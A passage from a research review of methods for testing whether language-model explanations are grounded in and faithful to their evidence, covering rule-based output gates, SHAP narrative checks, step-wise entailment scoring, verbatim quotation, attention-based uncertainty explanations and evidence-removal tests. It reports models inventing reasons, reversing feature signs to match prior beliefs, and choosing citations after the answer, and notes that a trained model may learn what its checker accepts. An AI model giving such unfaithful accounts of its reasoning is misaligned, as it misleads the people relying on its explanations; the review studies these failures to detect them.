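In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared real feature attributions with randomly chosen ones, without confidence scores. They tested whether an explanation helped GPT-5-mini predict a model's answer to a new question about the same passage. A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence raised the share of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote the top-ranked evidence as fluent prose, the gain was about 2 points. The rewriting model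 had instructions to add nothing, so the gain was probably smaller because it left out some of the evidence or made it vaguer.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding evidence step by step. Two language models, standing in for readers, guessed how large the errors were in another model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. They were right 35.8% of the time with the forecast and its inputs, 41.7% when SHAP values and the forecaster's overall error figures were added, and 39.2% when a written explanation was added as well. None of these differences was statistically significant. The two language models' confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, with most of the increase coming before they saw any explanation. A separate control experiment with placebo text found that explanations raised confidence because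 text was present, not because of what it said. A study that compared good evidence only with no evidence could mistake that effect for a benefit of grounding, which is why the shuffled records matter.

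## Checking the text against the evidence supplied

The most direct test of an explanation is to compare it with the record the explainer received. A program can do some of this alone, for example by checking whether a number in the text also occurs in the record. A person or a second language model has to judge whether a sentence claims more than the evidence supports.

### Six rules and a template

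Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, built an explainer for industrial sensors that relies on mechanical checks. When a tank reading differs from what operators expect, the process may have changed, the instrument may be failing, or something may have corrupted the value on its way to the screen. Conventional statistical detectors choose one of these causes or return "undetermined". A language model then describes the decision in two or three sentences and recommends one of eight permitted follow-up checks, two for each verdict.

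The operator sees the model's reply only if it passes six rules:

1. The reply has the required format.
2. It names the cause that the detectors chose.
3. Every number in the explanation matches a number in the record.
4. The recommended check belongs to the chosen cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause. (A program searches for listed phrases and makes allowance for negation.)
6. The explanation is at most 80 words long.

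The number rule permits rounding. A number *x* written with *d* decimal places passes if the record contains some number *a* such that

|*x* − *a*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Suppose the record contains a measured shift of 7.43 standard deviations. If the text gives the shift to one decimal place, the tolerance is 0.05, so "7.4" passes with a difference of 0.03 and "7.5" fails with a difference of 0.07. If the text gives no decimal places, the tolerance is 0.5, so "7" also passes.

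If a reply breaks any rule, or the model's server fails, the program shows a template in its place. The template gives the chosen cause and its meaning, two lines of evidence, the times, and a permitted check. Write *R*₁ to *R*₆ for the six results, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and *G* for their product:

- if *G* = 1, the operator sees the reply, which has passed all six rules
- if *G* = 0, the operator sees the template, which passes all six rules by design

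The final text therefore satisfies the rules whatever the model writes.

That guarantee is limited to what the rules check. The number rule checks that a number occurs in the record, but not that the text uses it correctly. Two accepted explanations gave the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the detectors' decision as the time a sensor had been stuck.

Klymenko ran four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on 260 synthetic incidents. One ran in two software frameworks, so there were 1,300 replies. The gate accepted 1,296 and rejected the other four because they lacked a closing brace. It therefore stopped no false statements in this run, and operators would have read almost the same texts without it. It is better seen as a safeguard against worse output from a later model or prompt.

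The rules also let through texts with almost no information. The smallest model quoted a measurement from the evidence in only 14% of its explanations. A typical one read, "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process", which is little more than the definition of a process change. The largest model quoted a measurement in 65% of its explanations, but took about 15 seconds to write each one, compared with a quarter of a second for the smallest.

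Klymenko then read 50 accepted explanations and rated 46 faithful to the decision and its evidence (grounded, in the terms used here). All four failures came from one 7-billion-parameter model. In three of them, it described growing sensor noise as a bias, which is a different fault. The rules could not catch this because they check the cause but not the mechanism behind it. The result deserves some caution because Klymenko built the system and was the only rater, and because eight of the ten texts from the smallest model just restated a definition, which makes errors easy to avoid.

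When the language models had to identify the cause themselves, using the detectors' evidence without the verdict, they were right in 47–59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. The 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 3-billion-parameter one. With only the raw readings, accuracy fell to 5–41%, and two models answered "instrument" almost every time. These are all small models by current standards, and a frontier model might close much of the gap.

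The detectors were wrong in 26 incidents, and every accepted text repeated the wrong cause, as the second rule requires. Such a text can be grounded, and even faithful to how the detectors reached their decision, and still lead an operator to repair a working instrument. Letting the models overrule the detectors wouldn't have helped, because the model that did best on these 26 incidents found the true cause in nine but disagreed with 89 of the detectors' 234 correct decisions.

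### Comparing a narrative with a SHAP table

Unlike a sensor message, which has one cause and a few numbers, a letter about a loan can make its claims in any order and wording, so a program can't find them by matching strings. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) solved this in *How good is my story?* with a second language model, the extractor. It reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP values and lists each feature mentioned, with the importance rank, sign (which way the feature pushed the output) and value that the narrative gives it. A program then compares this list with the table the explainer received.

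Suppose the letter to the loan applicant reads: "Your 48-month term counted most against you, followed by your balance of €150. Having no missed payments also counted slightly against you."

| Feature | Rank (letter / table) | Effect on risk (letter / table) | Value (letter / table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan term | 1 / 1 | Raised / raised | 48 / 48 |
| Account balance | 2 / 2 | Raised / raised | 150 / 150 |
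| Missed payments | 3 / 3 | Raised / **lowered** | 0 / 0 |

Each accuracy score is the number of correct entries divided by the number of entries the extractor found. This letter scores 3/3 for rank, 2/3 for sign and 3/3 for value. Swapping the term and the balance would have lowered its rank accuracy to 1/3, since both features would then be in the wrong place. Leaving out the €150 would not have lowered its value accuracy, which only counts values that appear in the text.

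To test the extractor, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had GPT-4o write 60 narratives from tables with shuffled SHAP values. The comparison with the original tables flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that members of the research team had written, and seven of those eight did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording.

In their most informative experiment, they inverted the order of the features and flipped every sign before the explainer saw the table, then scored the narrative against the original table. An explainer that reported the reversed table accurately, apart from ordinary slips, would score about 4% on the signs. The four models scored between 15% and 31% because they had turned many of the signs back to the more plausible direction. In the data on school students, this happened most with the number of classes a student had already failed, which is hard to present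 as an advantage.

Narratives also contain general reasons, such as "aggressive play is generally not appreciated in football", that have no counterpart in the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to check these with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sentence is under a language model. The check worked on 47 sentences that they had edited by hand to be unreasonable, with perplexity falling for only five. But it failed on the narratives from reversed tables. For two of the four explainers, these had lower perplexity than the normal narratives, probably because the models had written sensible-sounding reasons for the odd signs.

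### Which errors explainers make

In November 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues applied these scores to the letters from their five explainers. The letters concerned 400 people, 100 from each of four datasets of German credit applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. Each explainer wrote about each person under three conditions, in which the prompt disclosed protected attributes such as sex, age or race, withheld them, or replaced one with a false value. The replacement changes nothing else about the person, so it isolates the effect of the stated attribute.

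The extractor was a Grok model, from a company that had supplied none of the explainers. A manual check of 100 extractions found 94 fully correct. With the protected attributes disclosed, the accuracy scores across all four datasets were:

| Explainer | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
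| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

All five models copy values well. The expensive models get signs right more often than the cheap ones, and 71% accuracy is poor when a sign has only two possibilities. Even the best model misplaces about one feature in 13, which matters in letters that tell people what counted most against them.

In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. Ministral 14B and GPT-4o-mini did this to more than half of all favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 3%. In the credit data, having no checking account, no known savings or a credit history labelled "critical" counted in applicants' favour. GPT-4o-mini never described any of these three values correctly.

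Van den Bulck and colleagues identified two causes of error. One of them, the model's expectations overriding the table, is clearest in the employment data. Having one to five years of work experience always counted in favour of the Saudi employees, but GPT-4o-mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability. A larger share of women than men had that much experience (53% against 26%), so the text gave the most important feature the right sign for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Young employees had the same problem, and accuracy barely changed (34% to 32%) when the prompt presented them as older, so the label does not explain the errors.

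Invented reasons are easiest to see in the student data. For a third of the students, all three features in the prompt had pushed towards passing, yet they were assigned remedial classes. Two of the models then described strengths as risks. Students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o-mini also misstated the facts to some Saudi employees, telling people with outside job offers that they had few.

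The design of the record probably contributed to these inventions. The prompt included only the top three features, and the researchers had set the threshold for remedial classes at a 10% predicted chance of failing so that enough students would fall above it. With a threshold that low, a student could exceed it without any serious risk factors. The prompt contained both the probability and the threshold, so the explainer could still have written an accurate letter saying that the main factors were all favourable but the threshold for extra help was very low. None of the instructions directed it to that explanation, and a lender or school that wants accurate letters should probably add one that does.

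Accuracy scores for the SHAP features miss some unsupported claims. The prompt stated that the classifier had not used the students' health, but GPT-4o-mini still brought up health in 27.9% of its texts about students in poorer health, and in nearly half of those mentions it claimed that health affected the outcome. Health has no SHAP value, so the scores cannot count these claims as sign errors. When space is limited, even an accurate sentence can leave less room for other information. For 38% of non-white law applicants and 12% of white ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role. Texts with the disclaimer mentioned fewer than half as many of the applicant's other features.

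The study used one prompt template and one text per case, and all the decisions were unfavourable. Its error rates may not apply to approvals, where the text does not have to justify an unfavourable decision.

### Coverage of the SHAP values in a clinical system

Sign and rank accuracy measure whether a text reports features correctly, but they don't penalise it for leaving most of them out. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026), a system that predicts which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, includes a measure of omissions. It adds up the sizes of the larger SHAP values, ignoring their signs, and computes the share of the total that belongs to features the text mentions. In the loan example, the sizes are 0.28, 0.17 and 0.05, so a letter that mentions the term and the balance covers 0.45 of 0.50, or 90%.

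*NEURON*'s narratives covered 0.942 of this total. Like *OmicSync*'s grounding rate, this measure ignores direction, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues also use a stricter score that requires each feature's name, value and direction. The narratives scored 0.718 on this stricter measure.

The coverage figure is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, ordinary code writes the main features into the prompt, with their values and effects, so the explainer only needs to copy them. Second, the the score considers only the classifier's 18 clinical measurements. It excludes the classifier's other 32 inputs, which are numbers that summarise the patient's diagnoses, because they have no individual meaning. A text could therefore score 1.00 even if those 32 numbers had decided the prediction.

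*NEURON*'s record mixes evidence about the classifier with evidence about the patient, because the explainer also receives clinical notes and medical thresholds that the classifier doesn't read. A sentence drawn from the notes can be grounded and medically true even if nothing in it affected the predicted risk. A doctor may still want that sentence, but should know that it describes the patient rather than the model.

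A language model acting as judge gave the narratives an overall score of 0.807, against 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP values. Nearly all of the gain came from how sensible, useful and easy to understand the texts were. The two scored almost the same on faithfulness, at 0.761 and 0.753. The figures come from 30 rewrites with the patient's data held fixed, so they provide little evidence of how the system does across patients. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report that the explainer added outside information despite explicit rules against it. A small model they tried, Gemma 3 4B, sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the record showed neither.

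### Checking one step at a time

An explanation can also be an argument, in which each sentence builds on earlier ones. Then a single mistake can spread. Suppose a letter about the refused loan contains these two claims:

- A: "Your balance counted most against you."
- B: "So the length of the loan was not the main reason."

B follows from A, but A is false according to the record, where the term has the larger SHAP value. A checker that reads the whole letter may accept B because the preceding line, A, supports it.

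You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, propose ARES, a method that judges each claim using only the evidence and earlier claims that were themselves supported. It uses an *entailment model*, which returns the probability that a set of premises supports a claim. ARES keeps each claim as a premise for later steps with a probability equal to its own support.

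With invented numbers, say the record supports A with probability 0.05. If A is among the premises, B has support of 0.95, and if it isn't, B has support of 0.05. The score for B averages over both possibilities:

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

A checker that trusted A would have given B 0.95.

With many steps, there are too many combinations of kept and dropped claims to add up, so ARES samples them. For a chain with *m* derived claims, You and colleagues prove that

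*N* ≥ ln(2*m*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

samples are enough to bring every estimated score within *ε* of its exact value, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For ten claims, with *ε* and *δ* both at 0.1, that means 265 samples.

The "guarantee" in the title is a theorem that limits the sampling error in the score. It doesn't establish that a claim with a high score is true, or even that it follows from the evidence, because the exact score is computed from the entailment model's judgements. If that model is wrong about a step, more samples only give a more precise estimate of a wrong score. The method also takes the initial evidence as given and requires the text to be split into claims beforehand.

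ARES did very well on artificial logic puzzles made to contain spreading errors. In one, a chain applied a rule that didn't exist and then drew a valid conclusion from the result. ARES scored both steps at 0.00, while a checker that accepted all earlier steps as premises gave the conclusion 1.00. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES kept an F1 score of at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps, where the alternatives fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. (F1 combines missed errors and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

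The method's advantage nearly vanished on more natural reasoning. It scored 0.640 on one benchmark, about the same as a language model that judged the whole chain (0.643), and 0.708 on another, just ahead of the checker that treats earlier steps as correct (0.699). With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the entailment model, the 0.708 dropped to 0.498. Errors that carry over into later steps are rarer in these benchmarks, and the annotators did not always mark them, so the comparison may understate the method's advantage. It would still make sense to look for a better entailment model before drawing hundreds of samples.

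### Checking the premises before the answer

ARES checks reasoning that already exists, while *Audit-of-Understanding*, by Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025), checks assumptions before the model answers. It uses three prompts on mathematical word problems. The model first lists the assumptions it would need to solve the problem, such as a constant speed in a question about travel time. It then labels each one "supported" or "missing", depending on whether the question states or clearly implies it. Finally, it answers, with instructions to use only the supported ones.

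Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that the answer can't depend on an unsupported assumption if the audit makes no mistakes. The proof is short because it defines the final step as a function of the question and the supported assumptions alone. The actual system's last prompt, however, still contains the rejected assumptions, labelled "missing", and only an instruction keeps the model from using them. Deleting them from the prompt would bring the system closer to the theorem, although the model could still come up with the same assumptions again.

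They also derive an upper limit on the expected loss that audit errors can add, where loss runs from 0 to 1. Wrongly accepted assumptions add at most the expected number of them that the model uses. Wrongly rejected assumptions add at most the chance of each rejection times the harm of going without that assumption, summed over the assumptions. Suppose a problem could lead the model to make two unsupported assumptions, the audit accepts each 10% of the time, and the model uses whatever is accepted. That adds at most 0.2. If the audit also rejects each of three necessary assumptions 5% of the time, and going without each one adds up to 0.5 to the loss, that adds at most 0.075.

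These error rates are unknown for the models in the experiments. Each model also audited itself, so whatever led it to list an unsupported assumption may also lead it to approve that assumption. On Mistral-7B, the method raised accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting, but the gains on the stronger Phi-3.5 were marginal. The theorem is about how often unsupported assumptions still enter the reasoning, which these accuracy results don't measure.

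### Exact quotations that support only part of a claim

Another approach is to make the explainer quote its evidence word for word. A program can then confirm that the quotation exists, and the reader can compare it with the claim without opening the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 models with 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes. The models answered from sections of four clinical guidelines and had to attach a verbatim quotation to every clinical claim.

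Most models could do that, but the quotations often supported only part of the claim. The table gives results for five of the 14 models. A language-model judge decided whether the quotations supported every point of a claim. The last column also counts partly supported claims for which a model found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections supplied.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | After a search of the supplied sections |
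|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 copied its quotations perfectly, but they fully supported little more than a third of its claims. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The attached quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. Of the 401 claims that were not fully supported, 347 added details like this, and another 40 were stronger than the guideline's recommendation.

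The last column shows that most of the missing details were in the material the model had read, so the claims were usually grounded even though readers couldn't confirm them from the quotation. Claude Opus 5 put more information into its sentences than GPT-5.4 did, which explains only part of the gap between them. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues explicitly told them to support every point, but a gap remained.

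The judge agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81), though both annotators were on the research team. The same model ran the search used for the last column, and the 85.1% also depends on its judgement.

A genuine quotation doesn't show that the model based its claim on the quoted passage, because a model can choose an answer first and then find a passage to support it. A claim that matches its guideline exactly can still be bad medical advice if the guideline is out of date.

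### Better classification without better reasons

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) gives reasons to doubt that explanations improve automatically as models get better at the underlying task. The study tested models that classify memes as harmful or harmless and write a rationale for each decision. The evidence is the meme's image. A language model breaks each rationale into small visual claims, such as what an object is or who is standing next to whom, and a second step checks each claim against the image. The visual evidence score is the share of claims that the image supports.

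These are the results on one of the four meme collections, all with the same 7-billion-parameter base model:

| Method | Classification accuracy | Visual evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale, then label | 66.4% | 73.3% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Thyme, which can crop and inspect the image | 78.9% | 71.4% |
| Training that also rewards grounding | 78.0% | 94.5% |

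Thyme gained 12.5 percentage points in accuracy while its rationales became slightly less accurate about the image. The contrast was sometimes sharper with a larger base model. One method raised accuracy from 60.5% to 72.6% while its evidence score fell from 69.1% to 59.1%. On another collection, Thyme improved both, so a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the rationales got better or worse.

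Wang and colleagues found another kind of error in rationales that described the image accurately. A model can correctly label a meme harmful but name the wrong group as its target. A moderator who relied on the model would make the right decision but give a false reason if they had to explain it to the person who posted the meme.

The last row of the table comes from a training method that rewards a model for stating visual facts that pass a check, with an extra reward when inspecting the image makes the rationale more accurate than one written without inspection. It raised the evidence score to between 94.5% and 97.8% on all four collections while maintaining accuracy. Training evidently can improve grounding by a large amount. However, the training reward uses the same kind of fact-checking as the final score, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the checker accepts.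 The trained model also writes shorter rationales. Since the score is the share of stated facts that pass the check, a model can raise it by stating only a few obvious ones.

### An accurate text from an inaccurate record

All of these checks compare the text only with the record, so they would pass the loan letter based on last year's classifier. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores measure faithfulness to the classifier only if the SHAP table is fully faithful to it.

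The experiment with reversed tables shows what happens when that assumption fails. The researchers had altered the table themselves, so they knew that it misdescribed the classifier. A narrative that reproduced the reversed table exactly would have scored 100% against the evidence supplied, even though nearly all of its statements about what helped or hurt would have been false of the classifier. The narratives that changed signs back to the originals would have lost marks, although they came closer to the truth.

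Those explainers had no access to the classifier. They changed the signs based on prior assumptions about students and football teams. Prior assumptions also led to the false letters to the Saudi employees, but in that case the table was more accurate. Whether departing from the record improves or spoils a text depends on whether the record is right, which can't be determined by comparing the two. Someone has to change the model's input or computation and see whether the output changes.

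## Experiments that change or remove the evidence

Suppose the letter to the loan applicant gives a low balance as the reason for the refusal. To check whether the explainer got this reason from the record, the lender can delete the balance from the record and generate a new letter. If the new letter still cites the balance, the explainer has another source for it, such as the application form or a general belief about borrowers. The classifier's score stays at 0.70 because it doesn't use the record. To find out whether the balance caused the refusal, the lender has to change the balance in the application and run the classifier again.

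If an output depends on a piece of evidence, changing or removing that evidence should change the output. Much of the research concerns fact-checking, where a single language model reads passages, gives a verdict on a claim and explains the verdict. Deleting a passage therefore tests the verdict and the explanation together.

### What an unchanged answer shows

Suppose a model has to check the claim that a bridge opened in 1932. It receives two newspaper articles, A and B, that both give this date, answers "supported" and cites A.

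| Change | What it means if the verdict stays "supported" |
|---|---|
| Delete article A | The model may be using article B, its memory or a guess |
| Delete both articles | The model can reach the verdict from memory or by guessing |
| Change the date to 1934 in both articles | The model is overriding the articles or misreading them |

A model that reaches the same verdict after both articles are deleted didn't necessarily ignore them the first time. It may rely on articles when it has them and on memory when it doesn't. Changing the date is a more direct test, because the articles and the model's memory then support different verdicts.

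Checking only whether the verdict changes can also miss an article's influence. If deleting article A lowers the probability of "supported" from 0.95 to 0.60, the article mattered, but the verdict stays the same. Tests that track probabilities can detect the drop.

A changed answer can mislead too. Sun notes that removing text may take away useful context or produce an input unlike those the model normally sees, so the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the content of the deleted passage. Researchers therefore often run the opposite test as well, keeping only the cited text and deleting the rest. In the bridge example, deleting article A has no effect, but keeping only article A preserves the verdict, which shows that it was enough by itself. (A model that remembers the date would also pass this second test.)

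### Explaining uncertainty by pointing to conflicts

When passages disagree, a fact-checker may want to know which statements made the model unsure. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system called CLUE to identify those statements. The model reads a claim and two passages, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is neutral.

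CLUE first measures the model's uncertainty as the *entropy* of the three probabilities:

*u* = −Σ *P*(verdict) × ln *P*(verdict)

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over several verdicts. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat:

- 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 gives 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 ≈ 0.94 nats
- 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 gives 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150 ≈ 0.39 nats

The maximum for three verdicts is ln 3, or about 1.10.

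These scores are calculated from the model's raw probabilities, so any calibration errors in the probabilities also affect the scores. For example, temperature scaling with *T* = 2 would change probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and raise the entropy from 0.39 to 0.85.

CLUE then looks for the phrases behind the uncertainty. It uses *attention*, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each word when processing another. CLUE picks the last-layer attention head (one of many components that compute such weights) that matters most for the answer. It takes that head's weights between words in the claim and words in each passage, and between words in the two passages. For each pair of words, it averages the weights in the two directions. A clustering algorithm groups strongly connected words, and neighbouring words in a group form a span. The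 result is a list of span pairs, each with an importance score. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

The three most important pairs go to the model, which gives its verdict and then explains its uncertainty. In the simpler version, the pairs just appear in the prompt. The other version also steers the model's attention. In 100 heads, chosen because switching them off changed the entropy most, CLUE multiplies the attention on all words outside the chosen spans by 0.01 and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a head had given the spans 20% of its attention, they would now get

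0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) ≈ 96%

Steering makes the explanation focus on the spans but also changes the model that writes it. The entropy comes from an earlier pass without steering, so the text explains the uncertainty of the unsteered model.

The spans are often poor. Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs of spans, and 35 contained a fragment such as "D" for "vitamin D" or a phrase too vague to interpret, such as "is not". GPT-4o labelled 86% of the pairs correctly. Of the 21 mislabelled pairs, 13 appeared in an explanation.

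### Testing explanations by inserting words

Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflect the model's uncertainty by adapting the Correlational Counterfactual Test, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2024. The original test inserts a word into the input, measures how much the model's probabilities change, and checks whether the new explanation mentions the word. Faithful explanations should mention influential words more often than words that have little effect.

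The original test measures the change in the probabilities as *total variation distance*, half the sum of their absolute changes. CLUE's version uses the absolute change in entropy. If a word moves the probabilities from 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 to 0.05, 0.90, 0.05, the verdict flips and the total variation distance is 0.85, but the entropy doesn't change. The new test is therefore suited to explanations of uncertainty, but it would not detect a word that turned a confident "supports" into an equally confident "refutes".

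Sun and colleagues used 600 claims from HealthVer, which covers health claims, and 600 from DRUID, which is closer to everyday fact-checking. They made 12 altered versions of each claim and its passages by inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. They computed the correlation between the change in entropy and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. In the baseline, the model received no spans and had to find the influential agreements and conflicts itself.

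| Model and dataset | Baseline | CLUE, prompt only | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

The baseline's correlation is negative in all six settings, so its explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less. CLUE consistently improves on this, but mostly by raising the correlation to about zero. Even in the best result, 0.102, whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variance in the word's effect on entropy (0.102² ≈ 0.01). Sun and colleagues interpret each 0.01 as roughly one percentage point in the chance of mentioning an influential word. That would make 0.102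 an advantage of about 10 points, but the conversion assumes that groups such as mentioned and unmentioned words are roughly equal in size.

Four of the six results with steering are statistically significant at the 0.01 level. However, the calculation probably overstates the certainty, because it treats all 7,200 insertions in a dataset as independent even though each group of 12 shares a claim and passages.

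The baselines also aren't negative for all models and settings. With three passages instead of two, Qwen's baseline on HealthVer was 0.08, and CLUE with steering raised it to 0.13. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, scored 0.12 without CLUE, higher than any CLUE result in the table, and 0.18 with CLUE. All these models are small and old, and a current model might need much less help from the spans.

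In the main experiments, CLUE's explanations also left out most of the evidence supplied. In the setting with the highest coverage, they covered 44% of the supplied span pairs, or about 1.3 of the three per explanation, and 53% of the pairs they discussed had not been supplied. The reasoning model covered 67% of the supplied pairs, but 64% of the pairs it discussed had not been supplied.

Twelve people ranked explanations from the baseline and the two CLUE versions for 40 claims. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68% of the time. Chance alone would give about 67%, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. The figure for helpfulness was slightly higher, at 73%. The raters agreed very little with one another on most criteria.

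The test itself has weaknesses. A random adverb can shift the probabilities slightly by making a sentence odd, and a good explanation might reasonably leave it out. Sun also reports a broader objection to tests of this kind, that they may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. An explanation could mention the right words without coming from the same computation as the verdict. (Some later tests change whole concepts in the input instead of single words.)

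### Removing evidence from money-laundering alerts

Banks' monitoring software produces large numbers of alerts about possible money laundering, most of them false. For each alert, staff have to dismiss it, keep monitoring the customer or escalate the case. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tests a system in which a language model recommends what to do. The model receives numbered items, such as transactions, customer details, the rule that triggered the alert, bank policies and similar past cases. It must cite items by number and list supporting evidence separately from evidence that contradicts the recommendation or is missing. A program rejects citations to items that don't exist and amounts or dates that don't match, and sends the text back for correction.

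A language model can cite valid evidence that had little effect on its recommendation, so Torres and colleagues added two kinds of counterfactual check. In the first, the language model proposes small edits to the alert that should flip the recommendation, and a separate set of rules or a simple scoring model judges whether they would. The second removes or replaces an important cited item and runs the language model again. The model should stop citing a removed item and adjust its reasons or recommendation. For example, if an alert was escalated mainly because of a transfer to a high-risk account, deleting that transfer should weaken the case for escalation.

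| System | Valid citations | Sentences their evidence supports | Faithfulness under removal | F1 for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without retrieval | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The middle row shows why removal tests are useful. With retrieval alone, 96% of citations pointed to real items, but the model responded properly to losing an important item only 57% of the time. A bank that checked only the citations would have greatly overrated the explanations.

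The improvement to 0.76 is harder to interpret. The full system includes removal checks, and the evaluation uses nearly the same procedure, so some of the gain may come from building the system around its test. Part of the score is also easy to achieve, because the program already rejects citations to missing items. The rest depends on what counts as the "expected direction" of change. If two suspicious transfers each justify escalation, a good model should still recommend it when one is removed. Torres and colleagues explain clearly how a bad citation leads to a rewrite, but less clearly how a failed counterfactual check changes the recommendation or the text.

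The data were synthetic, because banks rarely release real transactions. The main dataset has over 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts, sampled from a statistical model of confidential data from the bank Spar Nord. Torres and colleagues also used a simulator that inserts known laundering patterns among ordinary payments. The simulator suits removal tests because the experimenters know which transactions belong to a pattern. But the public labels mainly separate suspicious alerts from normal ones, so the researchers had to define the "monitor" category themselves. They also wrote the policy documents and generated the case summaries. Real case files would contain more gaps and contradictions, and the 0.76 result might not hold for them.

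### Citations chosen after the answer

As with verbatim quotations, a model can settle on an answer first and find a supporting document afterwards. If it answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact, the citation looks the same whether or not the model used the document to reach its answer.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) called this practice *post-rationalisation*. (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a model retrieved documents to answer from.) They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Some systems are designed to write an answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations fail the last condition.

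Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. Each prompt contained a question from a Google user and five retrieved passages. The researchers took a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", for which it had cited a passage, and added the phrase to the end of a passage it had not cited for it. They then ran the model again to see whether it would cite the altered passage for that phrase.

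- When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936).
- For a document that the model had judged relevant but not cited, the figure was 57%.
- For a document that it had cited for something else, the figure was 55%.

A bare phrase at the end of a document is not evidence that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin, so these citations look like shallow matching. The low figure for random documents suggests that the document's topic also matters.

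The study's abstract describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is the rate at which the model cited planted phrases, not the share of its ordinary citations that it chose after the answer. The model may also have read the planted phrase and used it while writing, in which case the citation would be poor but not post-rationalised. The experiment tested only a compressed version of one model, which is now long out of date. It did establish that a correct citation needs a further test, which most evaluations at the time left out.

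### Verdicts that outlast their evidence

Removing cited text once may leave other support in place, so Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A model receives a claim and a set of sentences, and returns a verdict with the sentences that support it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for four rounds. They used only claims that the full evidence supports or refutes, so the model should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

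In one example, a Llama model checked the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the sentence stating this was removed from the evidence, the model gave the same verdict and cited another sentence that didn't support it.

These are the results on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns show accuracy after removal as a share of the model's original accuracy, with the original verdict still counted as correct.

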